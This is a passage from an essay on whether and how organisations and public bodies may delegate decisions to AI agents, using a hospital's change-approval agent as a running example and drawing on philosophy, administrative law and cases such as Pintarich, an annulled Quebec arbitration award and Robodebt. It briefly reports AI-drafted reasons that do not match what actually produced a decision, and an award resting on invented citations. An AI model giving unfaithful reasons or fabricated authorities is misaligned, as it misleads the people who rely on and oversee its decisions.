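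One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

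The hospital could easily create a crumple zone by accident. Suppose the AI agent only recommends, and the project manager must sign each of the 400 approvals a year. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, the reviews take about 267 hours, or seven working weeks. If the steering committee allows her one week, she has less than six minutes for each. Suppose one of the changes then stops laboratory results from reaching a ward. She approved it, and the register shows her signature, but the committee limited her review time and the supplier designed a screen that didn't show the link to the laboratory.

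Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which shows that this happens but not how often. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made real mistakes. Being in a poor position to decide well is a partial excuse, and it doesn't cover a project manager who had the 40 minutes and did not use them. Responsibility should therefore fall on whoever could have changed the outcome. If the committee sets the review time, it should answer for reviews that were too short, and the register should record what the project manager could see when she signed.

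### Decisions that people cannot challenge

So far the worry has been about who answers to the organisation. The clinics that make the requests have a different complaint, which is that the agent may turn them down for reasons they cannot examine. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms shape and limit what people can do. He means the word neutrally, and sets aside the familiar concern about secret collection of personal data. His concern is opacity, meaning that people can't understand the basis of a decision even when nobody is hiding it. The argument is short:

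1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces how far people can do either.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This is efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the software. He fears something similar in government. He thinks people subject to coercion should be able to examine the factors behind a decision, not just know the system's general purpose. Trade secrets, machine learning and layers of software built on other software make that difficult. He does not conclude that governments should give up such systems, since they can be more accurate and sometimes fairer than officials.

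The premise that algorithms reduce understanding is weaker for a change request than for a tax investigation. Suppose a clinic asks for a new report and the AI agent refuses. To contest this, the clinic needs to know which criterion its request failed, what evidence the agent used, and who can overturn the decision. It does not need to know what happened inside the model, just as it would not need to know what happened in a human project manager's brain. The agent's written explanation may not match what produced the refusal, but the person hearing the appeal can ignore it and judge the request against the published criteria. A clinic that knows which criterion its request failed and can appeal is better placed than one whose project manager replied "not this quarter". Public bodies may also have a legal duty to give reasons.

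Appeals are less useful for revealing patterns. If the agent approved 90% of requests from surgical wards and 70% from community clinics, each refusal might look defensible on its own. The clinics would see only their own cases and could not complain about a difference they did not know existed, so someone with access to the totals would have to compare them.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a decision-maker illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of the duties that rulers owe them, and that an algorithm does not seem to owe duties in the relevant sense. That may be a good objection to Danaher's argument about government by algorithm, but it does not help the hospital, which still owes duties to its staff and patients after it has delegated the decision.

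### Mateescu's five conditions

In the 2026 workshop paper *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the Paris philosopher Mateescu argues that delegation to a reliable and transparent system can still be illegitimate. Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation, which cover several of the concerns above. The table applies these conditions to the hospital.

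| Condition | What it requires | What the hospital would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Someone deliberately chooses what to delegate and can take it back | A written grant from the steering committee, with a way to suspend the agent at once | Approval powers arrive switched on in a software update |
| Bounded scope | Clear limits on what the system may do alone | £10,000 per request, a monthly cap and no prescribing changes | Clinics split large requests, or the agent starts calling in other AI agents |
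| Intelligible oversight | People can reconstruct what the system did, on whose authority and why | A register linking each approval to a criterion and to the grant | The log is complete but too long for anyone to follow |
| Contestability | People can interrupt, revise or refuse its decisions | A delay before changes go live, and appeal to a named person | The supplier builds the change before anyone can object |
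| Preserved human capacities | People keep the practice they need to supervise and judge | The project manager still works through some requests herself | After two years nobody could run the process without the agent |

The hospital could satisfy the conditions of authorisation and bounded scope before the agent approved anything, mostly through paperwork and software. Intelligible oversight and contestability would take more work, because they need people's time every week. A two-day delay on each change would remove some of the speed that made the agent attractive, though clinics that now wait three weeks might not mind.

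Preserving human capacities is the hardest condition to test, because the damage would be slow. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that found an association between frequent use of AI tools and weaker critical thinking, but acknowledges that the survey did not study delegation. The association could also arise because weaker critical thinkers use the tools more. The condition also needs a limit, since some skills, such as adding up budgets by hand, are not worth preserving. A sensible minimum is that the project manager could take over the whole process for a month if the hospital had to suspend the agent. If she worked through one request in four herself before seeing the agent's answer, she would practise on about two a week.

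The five conditions also leave things out, so they are better read as necessary than as sufficient. Mateescu has in mind a user who hands tasks to an assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot booking a restaurant, where the person delegating is also the person affected by the result. At the hospital those are different people, and the project manager could satisfy every condition as the "user" while the clinics had no appeal. The hospital therefore has to deliberately extend contestability to the clinics. The conditions also don't cover whether the project manager had the right to delegate, and excellent limits and logs would not make up for lacking that right. They omit competence too, because Mateescu leaves reliability to existing frameworks for trustworthy AI.

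### Whether some decisions can never be an AI system's

Mateescu's conditions describe how to delegate well. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that for some government decisions there is no way to do it. They call these the "non-delegable core": decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their argument does not depend on AI making worse decisions, a question they leave open. It can be put like this:

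1. Authority is legitimate only if someone bears responsibility for using it, and others can punish, remove or overrule that person.
2. An AI system can supply logs and pass audits, but it cannot bear responsibility.
3. In the core cases, rules written beforehand do not settle the answer, so the people who wrote the rules have not made the decision.
4. So a person must take part in making each of these decisions.

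They reject using a second AI system to review the first, because that lengthens the chain without putting an accountable person at the end of it. They also expect the problem to get worse as AI improves, because people defer more readily to a system that performs well, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The opposing view is that an AI system's authority is derived, as an official's or a committee's is. A steering committee has no body or conscience, but it may approve £1m because an executive board that held that power delegated it. On this view, an AI agent's approval is valid when its authority comes through a similar chain of delegation, which is also how Bucci and Lu describe automated systems. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) offer a useful comparison in *The Digital Gorilla*, although they discuss the power AI systems have rather than what entitles them to it. They note that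 people came to treat companies and states as actors because it was practical, and that the law assigns responsibility around them without supposing that a company has a mind.

The comparison with a committee is limited because an inquiry can question each committee member, whereas an AI agent has no members to question. Defenders of derived authority therefore have to rely entirely on the people further up the chain, and their argument depends on how much those people know and how far they can intervene.

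The argument for a non-delegable core is weak if it rests only on AI systems' inability to bear responsibility, because that would disqualify them from approving form fields as well as from deciding bail. Engin and colleagues do not go that far, and say that the core is irrelevant where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake, so their argument depends largely on the kind of decision. "Irreversible" also needs narrowing. Money paid to a supplier may never be recovered, and having a person approve the payment makes recovery no easier. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to check before acting, rather than to require that a person decide.

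The two views differ on fewer project decisions than they seem to. Both allow the AI agent to approve a new form field, but they differ on whether it may set a default dose or end a project on which a ward's safety depends. On the derived view, a board could validly delegate these decisions to an AI system, though doing so would be reckless. On the other view, the board has no right to delegate them. The derived view is the better account of ordinary project authority, most of which consists of people acting under limits that someone else set. But when a decision depends on a moral judgement that the grant of authority did not anticipate, the people further up the chain never made that judgement, and their authorisation cannot replace it. In those cases Engin and colleagues have the stronger position. Their rule works only if the person deciding has few enough cases to think about each one;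 otherwise it creates another moral crumple zone.

### From citizens to project teams

Both Danaher and Engin and colleagues write about public power. Danaher defines legitimacy as something that coercive public decision-making must have, but a project manager who refuses a form field is not coercing anyone. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy about it. That criticism is fair, and it would also apply to using the concept for project decisions without explaining how it carries over from government.

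Timcke (2025), discussing AI agents and democracy, lists three conditions for the legitimate use of decision-making power: equality before the law, the consent of the governed, and sufficient justification. A project team meets the consent condition better than a nation does, because suppliers bid for the work, employees signed contracts, and both can leave. Someone who agreed to work under a scheme of delegation has accepted that others will settle many questions without consulting them. For most budget and priority decisions, then, the team is probably owed only a valid grant of authority and a decent reason.

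An employment contract settles less when the decision concerns the employee personally. A nurse who agreed to take instructions from managers did not obviously agree to let software choose who leaves the project, and may have signed years before anyone proposed it. Quitting is also expensive for someone with a mortgage. Engin and colleagues make a related point about online platforms, whose users have a contract but no membership or representation. Such consent lets people leave but gives them no say in decisions, so the case for giving them reasons and an appeal to a person grows with what they stand to lose.

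Patients did not sign the project's contracts and have no seat on its steering committee, and a patient on a ward can hardly move to another hospital because a default dose has changed. The arguments about state power therefore largely apply to them, even if the hospital is private. The hospital should set the AI agent's limits according to whom a change affects as well as how much it costs.

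## Administrative law rules on who may decide

Administrative law controls how public bodies use their powers, and judges developed its rules on when officials may delegate authority long before anyone could delegate it to software. A legislature that gives a power to a minister, a council or a regulator has chosen who should use it, and people who lose out from a decision often complain that somebody else made it. A court reviewing the decision checks whether the right person made it, within the limits of the power and by a fair process, and does not normally judge whether it was a good decision. An accurate decision can therefore still be unlawful, and an AI system's competence does not give it the authority to decide.

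### Passing on a power

The basic rule is *delegatus non potest delegare*, Latin for "a delegate cannot delegate". In a judgment published by Lexum, a court in Canada's Northwest Territories explained that the rule exists because whoever granted the power had confidence in that particular delegate. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) adds that improper delegation lets the chosen person shed their own responsibility.

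The rule is only a presumption, so a statute can allow subdelegation openly or by implication. English courts find implied permission fairly easily. Butler's (2025) *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* describes cases in which judges held that Parliament must have expected an office holder to pass a power on because nobody could exercise it alone. For example, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner could not personally set the conditions for every protest near Parliament.

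Officials can also make decisions for a minister without this counting as delegation. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld a civil servant's order, made in the minister's place, requisitioning a company's factory. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, and that responsible officials normally act under their authority. Under the Carltona rule, the official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. Illingworth notes in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* that the ordinary requirements for supervising a delegate therefore do not apply.

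The courts have limited the rule in line with its purpose. When the House of Lords let immigration inspectors issue deportation notices for the Home Secretary, it required them to be suitably senior, and the two inspectors had 22 and 24 years' experience. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to let prison governors use the Justice Secretary's power to keep a prisoner in segregation beyond 72 hours, because governors hold their own office and the time limit existed so that someone outside the prison would check their decision. In *R v Adams* (2020), the court held that the Secretary of State should have decided personally whether to intern the Irish republican Gerry Adams. It relied mainly on the statute's wording, and the seriousness of detention without trial supported that reading.

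### Using the power properly

An official who holds a power can still fail to exercise it, for example by fettering their discretion, which means applying a fixed rule where the law requires them to consider each case on its merits. A public body may have a policy, but it must remain willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* recounts that judges vary in how strictly they enforce this requirement, and that some have let officials apply a policy almost automatically.

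A decision-maker acts under dictation when it lets someone else's opinion settle the matter. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused to let a company dig for minerals on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court held that he had not decided for himself. In 2005, the Court of Appeal let the Audit Commission, which rated English councils, adopt another inspectorate's scores. The inspectorate's weightings were transparent and objective, so the court could treat the commission as having accepted them.

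Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, concludes from these two cases that officials who rely on an opaque AI system would have to make their own decision in parallel. That would remove most of the system's benefit. An AI agent that applies written criteria falls between the two cases. The hospital can adopt the criteria knowingly, as the Audit Commission did, but it can find out how the agent applies them only by testing it.

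Who built the software may also matter. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar quoted by Zerilli, argued in 2018 that staff who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm could be fettering their discretion if their own organisation built it, or illegally delegating the decision if an outside firm did.

Decision-makers must also take into account everything the statute makes relevant and ignore what it excludes. Sales suggests that when an official has used an automated system, a court should examine whether the system's inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision. On this view, the court should also examine whether the official knew how accurately the system performs in live use, weighed factors it leaves out, and considered the uncertainty about whether the inputs cause what it predicts.

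English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and fairness often require them. Where the duty applies, courts resist reasons that officials produce afterwards, because even honest people may tailor their account to the challenge. Sales would give automated systems some latitude, since they may struggle to give reasons at the time of the decision, but he wants courts to look closely when the responsible official cannot explain the result. Current AI agents can give reasons at the time, though these may not match what produced the decision. Some decisions need almost no reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a ticket for a driver caught on camera running a red light, where a simple description is enough.

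### Whether the rules extend to machines

Sales warns against assuming that the Carltona rule covers automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to people also allows delegation to a machine. Legislators have rarely thought about automated decisions, so a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. The question may matter little when AI only assists an official who actively decides, but it becomes serious when nobody takes part in individual cases. Sales thinks that where a statute gives a person discretion, using a system without that person's oversight may be unlawful.

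He suggests that using AI could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. Many ordinary arrangements would not meet these conditions. For example, a clerk who reads the AI agent's approvals but must ask the supplier to reverse one lacks the authority, while a project manager who can reverse any approval but has never learned how the prescribing screens connect lacks the competence.

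These are one judge's views in a lecture, and no court has to follow them. Sales's earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), helps explain the caution by describing how English public law developed around individual human officials who had to explain themselves to a court. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, similarly argues that lawyers should doubt that statutory powers can be automated until the systems meet standards that assume a responsible human.

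Sales's worry about fettering applies more to older software than to current AI agents. He describes systems that apply the same rigid criteria to every case, but an AI agent can read a ward's explanation of why its request is unusual. Whether it may act on that explanation depends on its instructions. Sales also sees some value in uniformity, since courts have sometimes held that people are entitled to have a public body follow its own policy.

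### Butler's case that the rules are too loose

Butler gives three reasons for thinking that the law on delegation is too permissive to control AI systems. The first is that courts concentrate on the final decision. In a case about student visas, colleges issued confirmations that officials treated as strong evidence in an applicant's favour. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, because officials made the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants who had a confirmation. By the same reasoning, an AI system's recommendations would raise little legal difficulty as long as a person signed the final decision, even if that person lacked the time or knowledge to question them.

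Butler's second reason is that courts tend to treat a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. Since a minister cannot make thousands of decisions alone, judges conclude that the whole power can be delegated, including the few choices the minister could easily have made. The third is that the Carltona rule is permissive inside government but probably does not reach private contractors. A public body can get round that limit by having an official approve whatever the contractor's software proposes.

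Together, these features leave the most important choices with whoever designs the system. Suppose 360 of the hospital's 400 requests deserve approval, and the supplier offers two settings. One approves eight bad requests and rejects 18 good ones, while the other approves two bad requests and rejects 72 good ones. Choosing between them means deciding whether avoiding six bad approvals justifies rejecting 54 more good requests. The answer depends on the hospital's priorities, but a supplier's engineer could make the choice while installing the software.

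Butler finds a better approach in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), a case about the Conservators of the River Cam, who manage the river in Cambridge. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves. Once they had decided to prosecute unlawful punt operators, their river manager could decide on individual cases. Butler admits that policy and operations cannot be clearly separated, and doubts that higher courts will adopt the approach without legislation.

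For the hospital's small changes, it is better for the steering committee to choose carefully between the two settings once than for a person to approve each change. A project manager who signs 400 recommendations will probably rubber-stamp some of them. Changes to prescribing need both the committee's decision and individual approval, because a single mistake could hurt patients.

### Extending Carltona to algorithms

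Casale proposes treating the use of a machine-learning system as a Carltona arrangement. A court would then ask whether the official should have used the system for that decision, without having to understand how the system reached its answer. It would consider how serious the decision was, how capable the system was (in place of an official's seniority) and how much responsibility the official kept.

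The proposal relies heavily on how serious a decision is. Casale reads *Adams* as allowing courts to bar machines from grave decisions while permitting them to make minor ones. Butler's narrower reading seems right, because the statute's wording decided the case. Illingworth also notes that the court offered its more open test only as a provisional view. The Court of Appeal had also held in 1968 that the Home Secretary need not personally approve the breathalyser, even though innocent drivers could be convicted if the device was faulty.

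Illingworth doubts that a minister could hand decisions to a machine without being satisfied that it decides explicably, fairly and without bias, and would prefer a new statute setting conditions. Illingworth also criticises the idea of leaving seriousness undefined, because nervous officials would send decisions upwards to be safe. The hospital would have the same problem if it told its AI agent to refer "serious" changes to a person. A list of the screens and data the agent may not touch would work better.

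### Canadian and American tests

According to *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, by the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, Canadian courts require that the statute permit a subdelegation, expressly or by implication, and that standards, rules or conditions guide the delegate's decision. The presumption against subdelegation does not cover purely administrative tasks that involve no significant discretion. In 2026 a Quebec court relied on the maxim that a delegate may not delegate when it set aside an arbitrator's award that AI had helped to draft.

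*Morton v. Minister of Fisheries and Oceans and Marine Harvest Canada Inc*, a 2015 Federal Court case, shows how a permitted subdelegation can still fail. Licence conditions let a salmon farm bring in diseased young fish if, among other things, its own veterinarian judged the transfer low risk. According to the summary in vLex's *Morton v. Can*, the court found that the minister could subdelegate but had not done so properly, and declared the conditions invalid. An instruction that lets an AI agent approve any change it considers "low risk" has a similar weakness, especially if the agent's supplier is also paid to make the changes.

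Under the US Constitution, Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Since a 1928 Supreme Court case, Congress has had to give those it delegates to an "intelligible principle" to follow, according to Ballotpedia. The test is easy to pass, and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, notes that many people regard the ban on delegation as dead in practice. Congress must also be very clear when it delegates major questions. Courts then apply "hard look" review to check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they cannot judge whether its answer was right.

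In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded that government use of machine learning "can comfortably fit" within these rules, though they warned agencies against using it carelessly. Their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compares machine learning to the physical machines that governments have long used for weighing and measuring. Casale lists their three reasons for doubting that courts would treat using an algorithm like delegating to a person: the algorithm has no self-interest, officials control its goals, and it usually works as a measuring tool.

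Casale replies that learning systems keep changing after deployment and draw inferences that nobody specified. This reply only partly applies to the hospital's agent because, unlike Matthias's lift, the agent does not usually change between requests. The comparison with measurement suits a model that estimates a number for an official to use, but it is much less suited to an AI agent that weighs a clinic's reasons and approves the request.

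Later work has disputed or refined the 2017 conclusion. Bell (2021) argues that opaque systems which rely on unintuitive correlations threaten the principles that people should be judged individually by announced criteria, that rules should rationally serve their purpose, and that outsiders should be able to review decisions. Bell expects this conflict to restrain the most ambitious uses, at least for now. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai start from the errors and biases of human officials, and advise administrators to ask whether the conditions for using AI are present and whether it would do better than current practice. That comparison is sensible once an agency has the legal power to use AI.

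### Caputo's five lessons

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to consider when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. Legislatures and courts already oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, which resembles the problem of overseeing a capable AI system. Caputo draws five lessons:

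1. It is possible to balance giving a delegate enough freedom to be useful against the risk that it pursues the wrong aims.
2. Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and some matters may need to stay with people.
3. Procedures, such as giving reasons and considering the whole record, can partly make up for not understanding a decision.
4. Decisions improve, and gain legitimacy, when the people they affect can take part.
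5. Relying on someone else's greater expertise is not always a bad idea.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, offers no rules for deciding when to delegate, and accepts that much of administrative law does not fit the problems of governing AI. Both fields are also changing quickly, and the US Supreme Court is reconsidering basic parts of administrative law.

The lesson about procedures needs the most care. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems and monitoring their reasoning could eventually give a stronger guarantee than courts get from human agencies. But requiring an AI agent to give reasons does little by itself if the agent can write a plausible justification for almost any outcome. The hospital should also check that the agent's stated reasons predict what it does, which it can do with the same altered requests that show whether the agent tracks the hospital's reasons.

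### Questions for the hospital

The table turns the rules into questions about the AI agent that approves small changes.

| Rule | Question for the hospital | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Delegatus | Does the project manager's own grant let her pass approvals on, and to software? | The steering committee's scheme of delegation says so in words. A clause about "staff" or "officers" is not enough |
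| Carltona | Who answers for an approval as if they had made it? | A named person who accepted the role and can suspend the agent |
| Fettering | What happens to a good request that doesn't meet the criteria? | It goes to a person, who can make an exception |
| Dictation | When a person reviews a case, could they reach a different answer? | The reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree, and the register shows how often that happens |
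| Relevant considerations | Does the agent see everything that matters? | It receives the safety assessment as well as the price, and ignores how often a clinic has complained |
| Reasons | When did the reason enter the register? | At the time of the decision, and nobody can rewrite it later |
| Guiding standards | Would two careful people read the limits the same way? | "Under £10,000 and no effect on prescribing" passes, while "minor" does not |

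Two of these rules are in tension, because guiding standards favour precise limits while the ban on fettering favours flexibility. The hospital can satisfy both by giving the agent strict limits on what it may approve and no power to issue a final refusal. An odd but reasonable request from a clinic would then always reach a person. If the agent referred 60 of the 400 requests a year to the project manager, the manager would have just over one a week to consider properly.

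### Why a company might ignore all this

Administrative law rules on who may decide concern powers that come from statute, so they do not govern a private hospital group's project approvals. The group may largely organise these as it likes, within the limits that company law places on what directors can delegate. A public hospital, however, gets its powers from statute, and some of its decisions may be open to judicial review, though a dispute over a form field is unlikely to get that far.

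Some of the reasons behind the rules apply to companies anyway. The Federalist Society traces the ban on subdelegation to business dealings between private parties, where a principal who picked an agent for particular qualities did not expect a substitute. A steering committee that trusts an experienced project manager with £500,000 may likewise not expect an AI agent to take her place. Like a minister, the committee also needs to know who is accountable for each approval and where the agent's authority ends. Without recorded reasons, it could not tell whether a poor outcome came from a bad decision or bad luck.

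Caputo uses examples from inside private AI companies. One is how to divide a limited budget for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Caputo suggests that an AI system might reasonably allocate that money if it explained its choices and a person signed off on any huge shift. No court would require these checks, but the company would adopt them because they help keep the work on track.

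Other parts of the law do not carry over to firms. A firm has no counterpart to Parliament's right to choose who exercises a public power, because its board can change the scheme of delegation at its next meeting. A sponsor may follow a consultant's advice exactly, as long as she is prepared to answer for the result. The ban on fettering mostly does not apply either. A company may bar all software changes in December and refuse a ward that has a good reason for wanting one. That might be poor management, but the ward usually has no legal right to have its request considered on its merits.

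## Court rulings and statutes on machine-made decisions

Courts have rarely ruled on how the law treats decisions made by computers, and most of the software in those cases was much simpler than an AI agent. Legislatures have done more. Some statutes allow public bodies to let computers make decisions, and others protect the people those decisions affect. The statutes that give permission to public bodies are mostly irrelevant to a private hospital group, but the protections also apply to companies when their project software makes important decisions about individuals.

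### A tax letter with no decision behind it

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, owed about A$1.16m, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) describes what happened when his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. After phone calls that the two sides understood differently, the official handling the request typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The official didn't check the letter before it went out. It offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described that sum as including the interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest.

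In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest, so the tax office could not decide the question again. Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia rejected this. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle everything. But the official had not considered whether to waive the rest of the interest, so the letter was not a decision to waive it.

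Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually have both elements, but doubted that the test suits automated systems, since complex decisions made without human thought were quickly becoming common. He also found it artificial that the tax office could treat the payment arrangement as binding while rejecting what the same letter said about interest. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair, but thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur often. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

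The ruling is narrower than it seems, because the computer had only filled in a template and neither a person nor a machine had weighed up the waiver. An AI agent that compares a clinic's request with written criteria does reach some kind of conclusion, but the majority looked for the mental process of an authorised officer, which an AI agent acting alone doesn't supply. A court might accept the thinking the project manager did when she set the criteria, but the judges had no reason to consider that.

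Kerr has the better argument on fairness. A taxpayer who reads a letter cannot know what the official was thinking, and under the majority's test the person who relied on a software error bears the consequences. An organisation that wants people to rely on an AI agent's approvals should therefore state in advance that those approvals count as the decisions of a named person.

### An arbitrator and his invented authorities

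In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an arbitration award drafted with AI's help. Osman, a company that houses adults in care, had claimed about C$1.2m from a Montreal health authority for a period before its first resident arrived. Their agreement required written notice of any dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025 an arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

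His award relied on a legal article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which could be found. The reference numbers for the court judgments led to unrelated cases. His own reasoning relied on no other authorities, since the genuine ones appeared only in his summaries of each side's arguments.

Osman and its trade association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that the 90-day deadline broke a public policy rule against shortening the legal time limit for suing. Justice Sheehan rejected this because a Quebec court may not re-examine the merits of an arbitration and the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause. They also argued that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of this, but Sheehan held that proof on the balance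 of probabilities was enough. He inferred from the invented references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

The judgment supports a reading between a ban on letting AI draft a decision-maker's reasons and a punishment for one careless award. At paragraph 86, Sheehan concludes that the arbitrator the parties chose must draft the decision without delegating that task to third parties. His reasons are the parties' right to choose their arbitrator, the value of writing out reasons, the secrecy of deliberations, and public trust. Paragraph 87 allows help from researchers, clerks and translators, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. He also cites the Canadian Judicial Council's rule that judges may not delegate their decisions to a computer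 program.

Paragraph 88 of the judgment quotes another judge's view that people should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice, instead of banning it, but this does not settle the point. It is easy to confuse with paragraph 88 of the arbitrator's award, which the judgment reproduces because that paragraph relied on one of the invented cases.

The ruling bars an arbitrator from handing over the drafting of reasons, to AI or to anyone else, but a breach does not automatically undo an award. Sheehan writes that a court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. An award might survive if the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool only minimally or on a lesser issue.

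The award may have reached the right answer. Sheehan had found nothing in its conclusion about the deadline that offended public policy, and the next arbitrator could dismiss the claim again. But the parties were entitled to the judgement of the person they had picked, and an accurate answer from elsewhere could not replace it. Sheehan noted that in an ordinary appeal, a decision without errors might stand despite the breach.

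This is one judge's ruling about arbitrators, whom parties choose personally, so it has little bearing on a clerk who approves form fields. It is more relevant to the adjudicators and dispute boards that large construction contracts use to settle disputes during a project. One of its reasons applies more widely. Sheehan quotes the Court of Appeal's remark that people often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it in writing. A project manager who picks a supplier and then has an AI system write the justification loses that check. The loss matters little on a £3,000 change but may matter a great deal on a £3m contract.

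### Robodebt

A few invented references spoiled one award, whereas Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the dangers of automated government, says that Australia's "Robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments repeated a legal error across hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme began in 2015 and used fixed rules rather than an AI agent.

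Welfare recipients' benefits depended on the earnings they reported every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Software compared the two and asked people to explain any difference. If someone didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Someone who was unemployed for half the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half would have an annual income of A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, when they had earned nothing and reported it correctly.

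The scheme was unlawful because the benefit rules depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. It also left people to disprove debts that the government had never properly established. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no adequate basis. Huggins recounts that a Senate committee had already criticised the system in 2017 for a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage.

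A clerk who did the same averaging by hand would have broken the same law. Automation made the error easy to repeat and removed the staff who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense. Testing the software for accuracy would not have helped much, because it did the averaging correctly. The hospital should therefore test whether its AI agent applies the criteria the steering committee adopted, as well as whether it applies its own criteria consistently.

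A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to seek review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it called for a body to monitor and audit the systems. According to the MP Kate Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government accepted both recommendations but has carried out neither.

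### Australia's permissions for computers

Australia has many separate provisions that let computers make decisions for the responsible official. Huggins reports that a journalist listed 29 of them in July 2017, covering 11 federal agencies. There are now at least 46. They usually treat the computer's decision as that of a named office holder, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich*.

OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, requires legislation to expressly authorise any automated system that makes administrative decisions under it. It tells departments to take advice before automating decisions that call for discretion or judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or whether a course of action is in the public interest. Senate committees also check whether a system could fetter discretion.

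The note also requires a bill to nominate a natural person who is ultimately responsible for each decision. But its list of suitable nominees includes a body with its own legal personality. This defeats part of the purpose, because if the nominee is an agency, the affected person still doesn't know which human being has to explain the decision.

The previous version, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), said that whoever arranges for a system to make decisions should be able to replace them with their own, and recommended telling affected people that a computer had decided. It also noted that laws often forbid delegating the power to switch on automation. The 2026 version leaves out these details and refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements. A hospital could usefully copy the restriction on delegation. Its steering committee might let the project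 manager supervise the AI agent but keep for itself the choice of which kinds of request the agent may decide.

Express permission to automate a decision doesn't guarantee a good arrangement. In November 2025 the government made its Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for classifying how much home care older people receive. Human assessors entered the data but could not override the result, even when they thought it was clinically wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide gave outcomes for some of these: reviewers upheld 92 results and changed 132, while 215 applicants withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the results they examined. People usually ask for a review when a result surprises them, so the error rate across all assessments was probably much lower.

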